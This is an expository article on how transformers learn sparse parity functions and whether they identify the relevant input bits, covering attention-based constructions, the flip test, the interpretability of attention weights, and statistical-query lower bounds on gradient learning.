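# How transformers learn sparse parity functions, and whether they identify the relevant input bits

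## The sparse parity task and the parts of a transformer

A sparse parity is a function of a string of bits whose value depends only on whether an even or odd number of a few particular bits equal 1. Researchers in theoretical computer science and cryptography have long studied parities as a hard case for learning algorithms. More recently, researchers have trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on sparse parities. They give the network example strings with the correct answers but don't indicate which bits matter.

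In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) compare the task to a light bulb and a row of switches. Flipping any one of a few switches always toggles the bulb, whatever the positions of the others, and the remaining switches do nothing. An observer repeatedly sees the positions of all the switches and whether the bulb is on, and has to work out which switches control it.

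### Definition and a small example

Let the input be x = (x₁, …, x_d), where each of the d bits is +1 or −1, and let S be a set of k positions. The k-parity on S is the product of the bits at those positions. It equals +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. The positions in S are the relevant bits, or the support; the other d − k are irrelevant bits. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard version of the task, in which each input bit is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability and S stays the same for all examples.

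The same function can be written as a sum modulo 2 instead of a product, with 0 in place of +1 and 1 in place of −1. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) defines the label this way, as (h₁b₁ + … + h_d b_d) mod 2, where b is the bit string and h is a hidden vector with a 1 at each relevant position and a 0 elsewhere. Papers also differ in the sign of the label. For example, *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) puts a minus sign in front of the product, which doesn't change which bits are relevant.

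The table shows eight of the 64 possible inputs for d = 6 and k = 2, with S = {2, 5}.

| Row | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | Input in 0/1 form | Label x₂·x₅ | Label in 0/1 form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 001001 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 011001 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 001011 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 011011 | +1 | 0 |
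| 5 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 100100 | +1 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 110100 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 100110 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 110110 | +1 | 0 |

Rows 5 to 8 repeat rows 1 to 4 with every irrelevant bit flipped, and the labels stay the same. A relevant bit on its own doesn't help predict the label. Bit 2 is +1 in rows 1, 3, 5 and 7, where the label is +1 twice and −1 twice, and bit 5 is balanced in the same way. A half-right guess at the support doesn't help either. Predicting with x₂·x₃ gives the right label in rows 3 to 6 and the wrong one in the other four. These even splits also hold exactly over all 64 inputs.

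Yet flipping any one relevant bit always reverses the label. Flipping bit 2 turns row 1 into row 2, and flipping bit 5 turns it into row 3, both of which have the opposite label. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. A function of k relevant bits can have a sensitivity of at most k, and the k-parity reaches that maximum. The logical AND of two bits has a sensitivity of only 1, because flipping one bit changes the output only when the other is 1.

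### How many examples determine the support

With d = 6 and k = 2, there are 15 possible supports. With d = 50, there are 50·49·48/6 = 19,600 for k = 3 and almost 16 million for k = 6.

The number of examples needed to identify the correct set is much smaller. On uniform inputs, the parity on any wrong set agrees with the true label half the time, so each new example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. For d = 50 and k = 3, the expected number of wrong sets that fit 20 random examples is 19,599/2²⁰, or about 0.02. No method could manage with far fewer examples, because a yes-or-no label gives at most one bit of information about which set is correct, as Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. Telling 19,600 sets apart takes just over 14 bits. The number of examples needed therefore grows with the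 logarithm of the number of candidate sets, which is of order k log d. Going from 50 input bits to 100 adds about three examples when k = 3.

This count concerns information and leaves out computing time. Checking the candidates one by one still takes on the order of d^k steps for a fixed k. When the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to cancel unknowns, is much faster. In 0/1 form, every example is a linear equation in the unknown vector h. Row 1 of the table gives h₃ + h₆ = 0 and row 2 gives h₂ + h₃ + h₆ = 1. Adding the two modulo 2 leaves h₂ = 1. Rows 1 and 3 give h₅ = 1 in the same way.

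Together, the eight rows establish only that h₂ = h₅ = 1, h₃ = h₆ and h₁ = h₄. Four supports satisfy those conditions: {2, 5}, {2, 3, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 4, 5} and the full set of six. Knowing that k = 2 leaves only {2, 5}, but elimination doesn't use k, so it needs about d examples rather than k log d. Barak and colleagues give its running time as order d³. Elimination fails when some labels are wrong, because adding a false equation to a true one gives another false equation. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, uses imprecise averages over examples and has a formal lower bound close to exhaustive search.

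### Tokens, attention and the feed-forward layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Parity experiments need only a few of its parts, and often a single layer. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), for example, uses a one-layer design from Barak and colleagues on 40-bit inputs with 3 relevant bits.

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, and here each bit is one token. The network represents each token as the sum of two learned vectors, one for the bit's value and one, called the positional embedding, for its position. Attention alone does not depend on token order, so without positional embeddings the network could respond to how many bits are −1 but could not tell bit 2 from bit 5. Many parity set-ups add a CLS ("classification") token that does not represent an input bit, and the network's answer comes from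 the vector at that token's position. Paren's model has no CLS token and gives its answer at the last position in the sequence.

Attention carries information from the bit positions to the place where the answer forms. Multiplication by learned matrices turns the CLS vector into a query, and each bit's vector into a key and a value. The dot product of the query with key i is a score sᵢ. The softmax function converts the scores into attention weights:

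αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_d))

The weights are positive and add to 1, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the value at each position is the bit itself, the output is the weighted average z = α₁x₁ + … + α_d x_d. With six equal scores, every bit has a weight of 1/6. With a score of 5 at position 2 and 0 elsewhere, bit 2 has a weight of 0.967 and each of the others 0.0065. Finite scores never produce a weight of exactly zero, so the irrelevant bits always contribute a little to z.

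One such computation is an attention head. A layer usually runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, because, as Vaswani and colleagues note, a single head averages over positions, which makes it harder to distinguish information from different positions. The design in *Two Speeds of Learning* has 128 heads. A feed-forward layer follows attention and acts on each position separately. It consists of a linear map, a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, max(0, u), and a second linear map. A network built only from feed-forward layers is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is what transformers are usually compared with on this task.

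### Training

The learned numbers in a network are its parameters, θ, and they start at random values. At each training step the network computes answers for a batch of B examples, and a loss function measures how far those answers are from the labels. Gradient descent then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss on the batch fastest:

θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the average loss on the batch)

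The learning rate η sets the step size. Many experiments also shrink the parameters slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. For transformers, researchers usually replace the plain rule with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter. Barak and colleagues used Adam because their transformer converged on only a few small instances with the plain rule.

The network can be trained online or on a fixed training set. Online training draws a new batch at every step, so the number of examples grows with the number of steps. Training on a fixed set reuses the same N examples, and the network may fit them without learning the rule. Paren compares the two methods. In one configuration, 10,000 steps with batches of 256 on a set of N = 8,000 use each example 320 times on average. The same number of steps online would use 2.56 million new examples.

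### Two ways to compute the parity by hand

Someone who already knows S could set the parameters directly. Han and Ghoshdastidar analyse a solution for k = 2 in which each of two heads concentrates its weight on a different relevant bit, and the network multiplies their outputs. In row 2 of the table, x₂ = −1 and x₅ = +1. If each head gives its chosen position a score of 5 and every other position a score of 0, the first head outputs −0.96 and the second +0.96, because the other bits still receive some weight. The product is −0.92, close to the correct label of −1, and higher scores at the chosen positions bring it closer.

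Han and Ghoshdastidar build the multiplication into the output of their model. An ordinary feed-forward layer can also multiply two bits a and b, because their product equals |a + b| − 1 and two ReLU units are enough to compute an absolute value.

The other solution needs only one head, for any k. Let it give a weight of 1/k to every relevant bit and, ideally, nothing to the rest. If m of the relevant bits are −1, the output is z = 1 − 2m/k. The average thus reveals m, and the parity depends on m alone. What remains is to turn z into +1 for even m and −1 for odd m, which calls for a function that swings up and down like a wave. Yin, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Data Shifts Hurt CoT*, propose cos(kπz/2). For k = 4 it works as follows:

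| Relevant bits equal to −1 (m) | Average z | cos(2πz) | Product of the four bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The plain cosine is correct when k is a multiple of 4. For other even k, its sign has to be reversed. For example, when k = 2 and the bits are +1 and −1, z is 0 and the cosine is +1, but the product is −1. For odd k, the cosine is zero at every possible average, so a sine is needed instead. The shifted form cos(kπ(1 − z)/2) works for every k, because k(1 − z)/2 equals m. A feed-forward layer of ReLU units can approximate the wave with a zigzag of straight segments through the same points.

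The head can put some weight on the irrelevant bits without changing the answer. The sign of the cosine stays correct as long as z is off by less than 1/k, which is guaranteed if the total weight on the irrelevant bits is less than 1/(2k). With d = 50 and k = 4, that limit is one eighth, and the head meets it if the relevant positions score about 4.4 higher than the rest. The required difference in scores grows only with the logarithm of d. In 2021, Edelman and colleagues proved a general version of this construction for any function that depends only on how many of the relevant bits are set. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand for the parity of all the bits in a string. Their transformer also starts from an average, the fraction of bits equal to 1, because attention cannot produce a raw count.

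The one-head solution depends on the feed-forward layer. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) studied a single attention layer whose output goes straight to a linear readout. They proved that this model needs exactly m heads to compute the parity of m bits, regardless of vector size or arithmetic precision. Each head's output is a ratio of two sums in which every term involves at most one bit. Clearing the denominators for h heads leaves a sum of products with h factors each, so no product involves more than h bits. If h is smaller than m, every product misses at least one bit and therefore has zero correlation with the parity. A sparse parity of k bits likewise needs at least k heads, because holding the irrelevant bits constant reduces the problem to the parity of k bits.

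### Why researchers use the task

In both hand-built solutions, only the attention scores depend on the support S. Changing S from {2, 5} to {1, 6} requires new scores but leaves the values and the feed-forward layer the same. Finding the relevant bits is thus separate from computing with them, and an experimenter who chose S can check both. Comparing the positions the network uses with S tests the first, and comparing its answers with the true product tests the second. Theorems and experiments are needed to determine whether training arrives at either solution.

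When inputs are uniform, a learner also cannot pick up the relevant bits of a sparse parity one at a time, as it can in many prediction problems where each relevant input is somewhat informative alone. Edelman and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the examples look like random noise until the learner has identified the whole interaction. They treat the task as a simplified model of real tabular data in which the outcome depends jointly on a few of many columns. Wider layers and sparse starting weights, which had helped MLPs learn parities from fewer examples, also improved performance on 16 such datasets.

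## What counts as identifying the relevant bits

Researchers who report that a network has found the relevant bits may mean any of four things. They may mean that the network predicts the label correctly on nearly all new inputs (accuracy), or that its answers change with the bits in S and with no others (dependence). They may also mean that someone can read S from the attention weights or other parameters (legibility), or that some procedure, which need not involve a neural network, outputs S when given the examples (recovery).

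One of these can hold without another. Gaussian elimination recovers S from error-free examples without training a model. A transformer whose heads attend to the right bits, but whose feed-forward layer can't yet multiply them, is legible and may still be right only half the time. But on uniform inputs, a short proof shows that accuracy implies dependence, which in turn implies recovery.

### The flip test

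Let e be the fraction of all 2^d inputs on which the network's answer differs from the true parity. The flip test for bit i checks whether flipping that bit in a random input changes the network's answer. The flip rate of bit i, also called its influence, is the fraction of inputs on which the answer changes. The function's sensitivity is the sum of the flip rates of all d bits.

The proof has three steps:

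1. If an input is uniformly random, so is the same input with bit i flipped. The network therefore errs on the original with probability e and on the flipped copy with probability e.
2. The probability that it errs on at least one of the two is at most 2e.
3. In all other cases both answers equal the true parity, which changes if bit i is relevant and stays the same if it isn't. The network's answer does likewise.

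The flip rate is therefore at least 1 − 2e for a relevant bit and at most 2e for an irrelevant one. If e is below 1/4, these ranges don't overlap, and S is exactly the set of bits with a flip rate above one half.

| Error e | Flip rate of a relevant bit | Flip rate of an irrelevant bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | at least 0.90 | at most 0.10 |
| 0.10 | at least 0.80 | at most 0.20 |
| 0.20 | at least 0.60 | at most 0.40 |
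| 0.25 | at least 0.50 | at most 0.50 |

The flip test takes little compute. For e = 0.05 and d = 50, 27 random inputs are enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that any of the 50 bits lands on the wrong side of one half is then below 1%. Testing the 27 inputs and all their single-bit flips takes 1,377 runs of the network. The test requires no labels and no access to the network's parameters, although estimating e beforehand does require labelled examples.

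An error below 1/4 also rules out every other parity as an explanation of the network's answers. The product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of their sets, because the shared bits cancel: (−1)² = 1. This product is −1 on half of all inputs, so the two parities disagree on exactly half. Wherever they disagree, the network's answer differs from one of them. If the network were within e of both, they could disagree on at most 2e of the inputs, which is less than half when e is below 1/4. A network that matches one parity on 95% of inputs must therefore match every other parity on between 45% and 55%.

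The threshold of 1/4 can't be raised. For example, a network that outputs x₁x₂ when x₄ is +1 and x₁x₃ when x₄ is −1 agrees with each of these two parities on three quarters of all inputs. Bits 2, 3 and 4 all have a flip rate of one half, and the network's outputs give no reason to prefer {1, 2} to {1, 3}.

A less accurate network still narrows down which set of bits could be the relevant one. The correlation between the network's answer and a given parity, called a Fourier coefficient, equals 1 − 2e, where e is the network's error measured against that parity. The squares of the coefficients for all possible sets add up to 1, so the network can have error e or less against at most 1/(1 − 2e)² parities. At 60% accuracy, that leaves at most 25 candidate sets, but flipping single bits may not be enough to find them.

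### What the proof leaves open

The bounds describe averages over inputs. Suppose S = {2, 5} and a network answers correctly unless bits 7 to 11 are all −1, when it gives the opposite answer. It errs on 1 input in 32, about 3%. Bit 7 has a flip rate of 1/16, which equals the maximum of 2e, and the flip test correctly identifies {2, 5}. But the network's answers still depend on five irrelevant bits, and it would be wrong on every input from a source that always sets those five to −1.

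A rarer trigger would probably go unnoticed. If the network failed only when 20 particular irrelevant bits were all −1, it would fail on about one in a million inputs, and a random test set of 10,000 would contain no failures about 99% of the time. High accuracy therefore shows that the network depends on S for most inputs, but showing this for every input requires either an exhaustive check or an analysis of the network's parameters.

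The first step of the proof also requires uniform inputs, so that the flipped input is as likely as the original. If the inputs are not uniform, a network can be accurate without using the right bits. For example, if bit 3 always equals bit 2 in the data, x₃x₅ predicts the label as well as x₂x₅.

### Full accuracy as a definition of finding S

Edelman and colleagues (2023) treat identifying the relevant bits as equivalent to perfect accuracy. They define the learning problem as identifying S, the set of relevant bits, from uniformly random examples, and restate this as producing a classifier with 100% accuracy without knowing S in advance.

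For uniform inputs, knowing S is equivalent to having a perfect classifier. Multiplying the bits in S gives a perfect classifier, and evaluating a perfect classifier on one input and its d single-bit flips (51 evaluations for d = 50) reveals S, because only flips of relevant bits change the output. The experiments on two-layer MLPs used a looser standard, counting a training run as successful if the network erred on at most 10% of 10,000 held-out inputs. That is still well below the threshold of 1/4. At 10% error, flipping a relevant bit changes the output on at least 80% of inputs, while flipping an irrelevant bit changes it on at most 20%, so the network from every successful run contained enough information to identify S.

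The definition doesn't cover legibility, and the paper also uses "identified" in a weaker sense. According to its summary of the theoretical results, gradient descent identifies the relevant coordinates within a few steps under two kinds of starting weights. For one kind, the theorem guarantees that the whole network reaches a low loss. For the other, in which each neuron starts with fewer than k large weights, the theorem covers a single step and guarantees only that some part of the network approximately computes the parity. After that step, the whole network may still be inaccurate, and a person who didn't know S would first have to find the part that works. Edelman and colleagues conjecture that further training would remove the interfering weights.

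### Attention weights as evidence

Each head assigns one attention weight to each input position, but these weights alone may not identify S. A weight only measures how much of a position's value enters the head's output, not how later layers use that output.

A transformer can attend strongly to a bit that has no effect on its output. Suppose d = 6, S = {2, 5}, and a transformer has two heads, one giving bit 2 a score of 5 and the other giving bit 5 a score of 5, with all other scores at 0. A feed-forward layer multiplies their outputs. If we add a third head that gives bit 4 a score of 5, but set the feed-forward weights that read this head to zero, bit 4 doesn't affect the output. The attention map still shows bits 2, 4 and 5 with a weight of 0.967 each, so we can't tell from the map that bit 4 is irrelevant.

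The flip test shows that the answer does not depend on bit 4. Flipping that bit shifts the outputs of the two useful heads by only 0.013 each and never changes the sign of the answer. An ablation, which disables one component and checks what changes, helps show where the computation takes place. Setting the third head's output to zero changes no answers, while zeroing the output of the head on bit 2 lowers accuracy to about 50%.

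Ablation can also mislead. Suppose that two heads attend to bit 2 and the feed-forward layer uses the average of their outputs. The layer computes |a + b| − 1, where a is the signal from bit 2 and b is the signal from the other relevant bit. Disabling either head halves a, but the answer keeps its sign. Each head therefore looks dispensable, even though the network needs bit 2. Flipping bit 2 in the input avoids this problem.

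A network can also use S without any sign of it in the attention weights. Every position can have the same weight, 1/d, while the feed-forward layer selects the relevant bits. This can work if the value vector at each position stores its bit in a separate coordinate, because the equal-weight average then still contains all d bits, each divided by d. The attention map is the same for every possible S, but the flip test still works.

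#### Evidence from text classifiers and bracket matching

The published debate about attention weights began with recurrent networks for text, an older design to which researchers had added attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the learned weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. In the same year, Serrano and Smith tested the weights by removing words. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), words with the highest weights usually influenced the output more than those with the lowest, but many words had to be removed before the classifier's decision changed.

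Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test has to involve the whole model. They trained models to reach similar predictions with very different attention weights, but a simple diagnostic model did poorly when its attention was fixed to those weights. On some datasets, equal weights for all words did about as well as learned ones, so the learned weights could explain little there. Both sides' results fit the view that attention weights carry some information about which inputs matter, but too little to replace an intervention on the inputs.

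Bracket matching is a more controlled test of transformers. An intuitive solution is to attend to the most recent open bracket that has no partner yet. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can instead solve the task with uniform attention, and models they trained with attention fixed to be uniform were more than 99% accurate. They also trained ordinary two-layer models with one head per layer, all of which reached at least 97% accuracy. To see whether these had converged on a common pattern, they compared the attention maps from 40 random starts on the same string. The average squared difference between two maps was 2.20 with positional embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random maps.

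The architecture made a large difference, however. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer so that it passed on only each bracket's type and nesting depth, the variation fell to 0.24. They also found tidy attention patterns that had nothing to do with the task. Some transformers that had learned to copy their input with over 96% accuracy had heads that attended to closing brackets. Transformers can copy without attention, because their residual connections carry each token's vector past the attention step.

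Wen and colleagues also discuss why earlier ablation studies of language models disagreed about whether heads with interpretable patterns matter more. When researchers disabled one head and left the others unchanged, the most important heads mostly lacked interpretable patterns. But when they trained a model to work with few heads, most of the heads that remained had a recognisable function. Wen and colleagues suggest that the studies measured different kinds of importance. Retraining lets the other heads compensate, but it may also change what those heads do, so the result may not apply to the original network.

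#### Large weights with small effects

Large language models often give a large share of their attention to tokens that contribute little to the task, which the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls attention sinks. In LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. The study *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) disabled heads one at a time in three models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Removing a head that attended mainly to the start token had minimal effect on scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

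An attention weight alone doesn't show whether a position matters, because the head multiplies each weight by a value, which may be close to zero. A sink can therefore be harmless. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) measured both weights and values in models that process images and text. In several model families, sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the head's output, and removing them hardly changed the output's direction. In Gemma-4, however, the sinks had values of ordinary size and supplied most of the output.

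Training can make attention easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes typical attention patterns as diffuse and difficult to interpret or audit. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained models with up to 7 billion parameters, using a penalty on attention connections. The connections could be cut to about 0.4% of their original number without worsening the original training loss. Most of the original connections were therefore unnecessary, so it is risky to treat every visible attention weight as a sign of relevance. The sparser models also used far fewer components for specific tasks.

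#### Evidence from parity networks

The strongest evidence that S can be read from attention comes from work on parity itself. For k = 2, Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that one sufficiently large gradient step, computed over all possible inputs, gives each head an attention weight of nearly 1 on its own relevant bit, with high probability over the random initialization. In their experiments with d = 30, the weights also became informative about the relevant bits within a few passes over a finite training set. They contrast this with MLPs, where the few neurons learning the right bits are hard to distinguish from the many others before training converges.

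Han and Ghoshdastidar's model cannot have a misleading head like the third one in the example above. Attention depends only on position, the values are the bits themselves, and a fixed formula multiplies the outputs of the two heads, so no later layer can ignore either output. A mask also keeps the CLS token from attending to itself and acting as a sink. They note that the fixed formula no longer applies for k above 2. In an ordinary transformer with a trained feed-forward layer, the same attention map would be weaker evidence that the model had identified the relevant bits.

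Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, trained transformers with four layers of four heads each on parities of k = 3 bits out of d = 30. They tracked the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a head concentrates on a few positions. Entropy fell sharply just as accuracy jumped, both with and without written-out intermediate steps. But low entropy doesn't establish that the heads attend to the relevant bits, because a head concentrated on an irrelevant bit would have equally low entropy. They proved that a simplified one-layer model attends to the correct bit at each step, but only for examples with intermediate steps.

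Partway through training, correlations between the network's output and individual input bits can also reveal S. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an MLP with 50,000 hidden units on parities with d = 100 and k = 6, and measured these correlations. Midway through the jump in accuracy, the six relevant bits stood out clearly from the other 94. The correlations faded with further training because a parity of two or more bits is uncorrelated with any single bit, so a network with error e can have a correlation of at most 2e with any one bit. The flip test, by contrast, comes with a guarantee once the error is below 1/4.

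### Recovering S from noisy examples

Recovery from the data alone is harder when some labels are wrong. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2024) considers uniform inputs whose labels are each reversed with some probability below one half. It shows that estimating how many bits are relevant, even to within a large factor, is no easier than finding out which ones are. Any polynomial-time estimator would yield a polynomial-time algorithm that finds S for some k that grows with d, and nobody knows of such an algorithm.

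The proof turns the estimator into a test for each bit. With bits and labels written as 0s and 1s, the test adds bit i to every label modulo 2. If bit i is relevant, it cancels, and the new labels follow a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, they follow a parity of k + 1 bits. The test then shuffles the positions at random many times and averages the estimator's results, so that the average depends only on the number of relevant bits. Because the estimates must grow with that number, the averages at k − 1 and k + 1 differ by a detectable amount for some k. For parities of that size, the average shows whether bit i belongs to S, and repeating the test for every i gives the whole set.

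An anonymous reviewer suggested to Bshouty and Haddad a second proof that closely resembles the flip test but works on the data instead of a network. It starts from a program that can tell examples of a k-parity from examples with random labels, and replaces bit i in every example with a new random bit. If bit i is irrelevant, the examples still match the same parity, but if it is relevant, the labels are now unrelated to the inputs. The program's output therefore shows whether bit i belongs to S.

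A further theorem extends the result to parities of every size. An estimator that is accurate to within a constant factor and runs in time T(d) would give a learning algorithm that runs in time T(n) times a polynomial factor, where n is of order d². The fastest known algorithm for noisy parities of unknown size takes 2^O(d/log d) steps.

These results apply when k grows with d. For a fixed k such as 3 or 4, trying every set takes polynomial time even with noise, and is feasible at the sizes experimenters usually train on. The results also concern finding S from data, not from a trained network. Given a network with any fixed accuracy above three quarters on uniform inputs, the flip test recovers S using on the order of d log d runs of the network. So a training method that reliably produced such networks from noisy examples in polynomial time, for growing k, would solve the same open problem.

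## Why parity is easy to represent but hard to learn

Anyone who knows S, the set of relevant bits, can write down a transformer for the sparse parity in a few lines. Training has to find S first, which is hard because on uniform inputs a wrong guess that shares most of its bits with S is no more accurate than one that shares none.

### Nearly correct guesses score 50%

The correlation between two parities is the average of their product over all 2^d inputs. For two different sets S and T, the shared bits cancel, as before, and leave the parity of the bits in only one set. If i is one of these remaining bits, we can pair each input with the input that differs from it only in bit i. The product is +1 on one member of each pair and −1 on the other, so every pair contributes zero. The correlation is therefore 0, and the two parities agree on exactly half of all inputs.

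The proof doesn't depend on how much S and T overlap. For d = 50 and k = 3, 141 of the wrong sets contain two of the three relevant bits and 16,215 contain none, but the parity of each set matches the label 50% of the time. Dropping a relevant bit from the guess also gives 50% accuracy, just as swapping it for a wrong one does. For many other functions, a partly correct guess does better than chance. If the label were the majority vote of three bits, a learner that had found only one of them would already be right 75% of the time, and could improve its guess one bit at a time.

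### The statistical query bound

The statistical query model covers a much wider range of methods than comparing guesses by their accuracy. Kearns introduced it in the early 1990s to design learning algorithms that tolerate wrong labels, and *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys the work that followed. Instead of seeing examples, the learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. An oracle then returns some number within τ of the true average of q. Any number in that range is allowed, so the learner can't count on the error being random.

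To see why parities are hard in this model, split the query into a part that ignores the label and a part that uses it:

q(x, y) = a(x) + y·g(x), where g(x) = [q(x, +1) − q(x, −1)] / 2

The average of a(x) is the same for every S, so only the average of y·g(x) depends on S. This average is the correlation between g and the true parity, which is a Fourier coefficient of g. Because parities are uncorrelated, the squares of g's Fourier coefficients add up to the average of g², which is at most 1. Fewer than 1/τ² sets can therefore have a coefficient larger than τ in absolute value. If S is any other set, the oracle may answer as though the coefficient were zero, and the learner then rules out fewer than 1/τ² candidates.

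The number of queries must therefore be at least about τ² times the number of candidate sets. With d = 50, k = 3 and τ = 0.1, each query excludes fewer than 100 of the 19,600 sets, so the learner needs about 196 queries. For k = 6 it needs almost 159,000. A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries, but estimating an average to within τ takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, so the number of queries times the examples per query is still at least on the order of the number of sets, which grows like d^k for fixed k. Barak and colleagues state this bound as a requirement that T/τ² be at least of order d^k, where T is the number of queries.

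Accepting lower accuracy does not make parity much easier to learn. A predictor that is only slightly better than chance must still correlate with the true parity, and no single predictor can correlate noticeably with more than a few of the candidate parities.

Reyzin also reports a result by Yang for an honest oracle, which draws fresh examples for each query and returns their average instead of always picking the least helpful answer. A learner that uses this oracle still needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the number of candidate sets. For d = 50 and k = 3, that is on the order of thousands, although about 20 examples are enough to determine S.

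The bound depends on the learner working with averages. Gaussian elimination, the one known shortcut for parity, is not subject to it because it combines individual examples exactly, but it breaks down when some labels are wrong. By contrast, Kearns proved that any efficient statistical query algorithm, which learns from averages, can be made to work with randomly flipped labels.

### Why the bound is usually applied to gradient descent

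A gradient is an average over examples, so each of its coordinates is the answer to a query. Take the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)², where f is the network's output. Its derivative with respect to a parameter is f·∂f − y·∂f, where ∂f is the derivative of the output, and only the second term depends on the labels. The sum-of-squares argument then limits how much the gradient can reveal about S. If S is chosen at random, the part of the population gradient that depends on it has a typical size (root mean square) of at most the typical size of ∂f divided by the square root of the number of candidate sets. For d = 50 this gives:

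| k | Candidate sets | Largest typical size of the part that depends on S, relative to ∂f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14% |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0.7% |
| 6 | 15.9 million | 0.025% |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.000009% |

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) made this argument for parities of arbitrary size, where the relevant part of the gradient shrinks exponentially with d. The argument holds for any network architecture, however complex. Changing the optimizer doesn't help either. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) counts Adam among the methods that such results cover, because Adam also learns about the target only through approximate gradients.

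A low-information gradient does not prove that training fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct a parity from gradients that are each computed on one random input. With a batch size of one and exact arithmetic, a gradient can reveal the whole example, and a network built for the purpose could then do something like Gaussian elimination.

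*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that what stochastic gradient descent can learn depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ in the gradients. If bρ is small enough, stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. This is because each example contributes 1/b of the average gradient, and rounding much finer than that leaves individual examples recoverable. If bρ² is large enough, the rounding error exceeds the sampling error, which is about 1/√b, and stochastic gradient descent can do no more than a statistical query algorithm.

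Ordinary training doesn't meet the second condition. With a batch of 256, the rounding error in the gradient would have to be around 0.06, but standard 32-bit numbers are accurate to about seven digits. The proof of the d^k bound therefore doesn't cover the way people actually train transformers. Researchers apply the bound anyway because, as Barak and colleagues note, the known way of beating it with gradient descent requires a very particular network. Barak and colleagues also measured training times close to the bound on ordinary networks.

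*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) also turns the bound into a requirement on the network's "effective width", a quantity based on the activities of the hidden units at the start of training. If this width is too small for the number of candidate sets, the gradient answers can all be zero for different supports, and training then cannot make progress towards any particular S.

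### The parity of all d bits is a different problem

The statistical query bound depends on the number of candidate sets, and only one set contains all d bits. A learner that knows the task is full parity can therefore output the answer without any data. Experiments have repeatedly found that transformers struggle with full parity, but the bound can't explain why, so the explanation has to come from the architecture.

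Part of the difficulty is a limit on what a shallow transformer can represent. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer with a fixed number of heads and fixed vector and feed-forward layer sizes can compute the parity of all bits at every input length, even if its weights have unlimited precision.

Their proof compares average sensitivities. It starts from the fact, which Rajaraman and colleagues also used to count heads, that a head's output is a ratio of sums whose terms each involve at most one input bit. The later steps use a fixed number of additions, multiplications and comparisons. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, the final answer then depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree in the input bits. Kane showed in 2014 that the sign of such a polynomial has an average sensitivity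 of at most about √d, up to logarithmic factors, so the whole transformer has the same limit. Full parity has an average sensitivity of d, which exceeds this limit when d is large enough.

The limit is nearly tight, because a one-layer transformer can compute the majority vote of all d bits, which has average sensitivity of order √d. For 101 bits, majority's average sensitivity is about 8, compared with 101 for parity.

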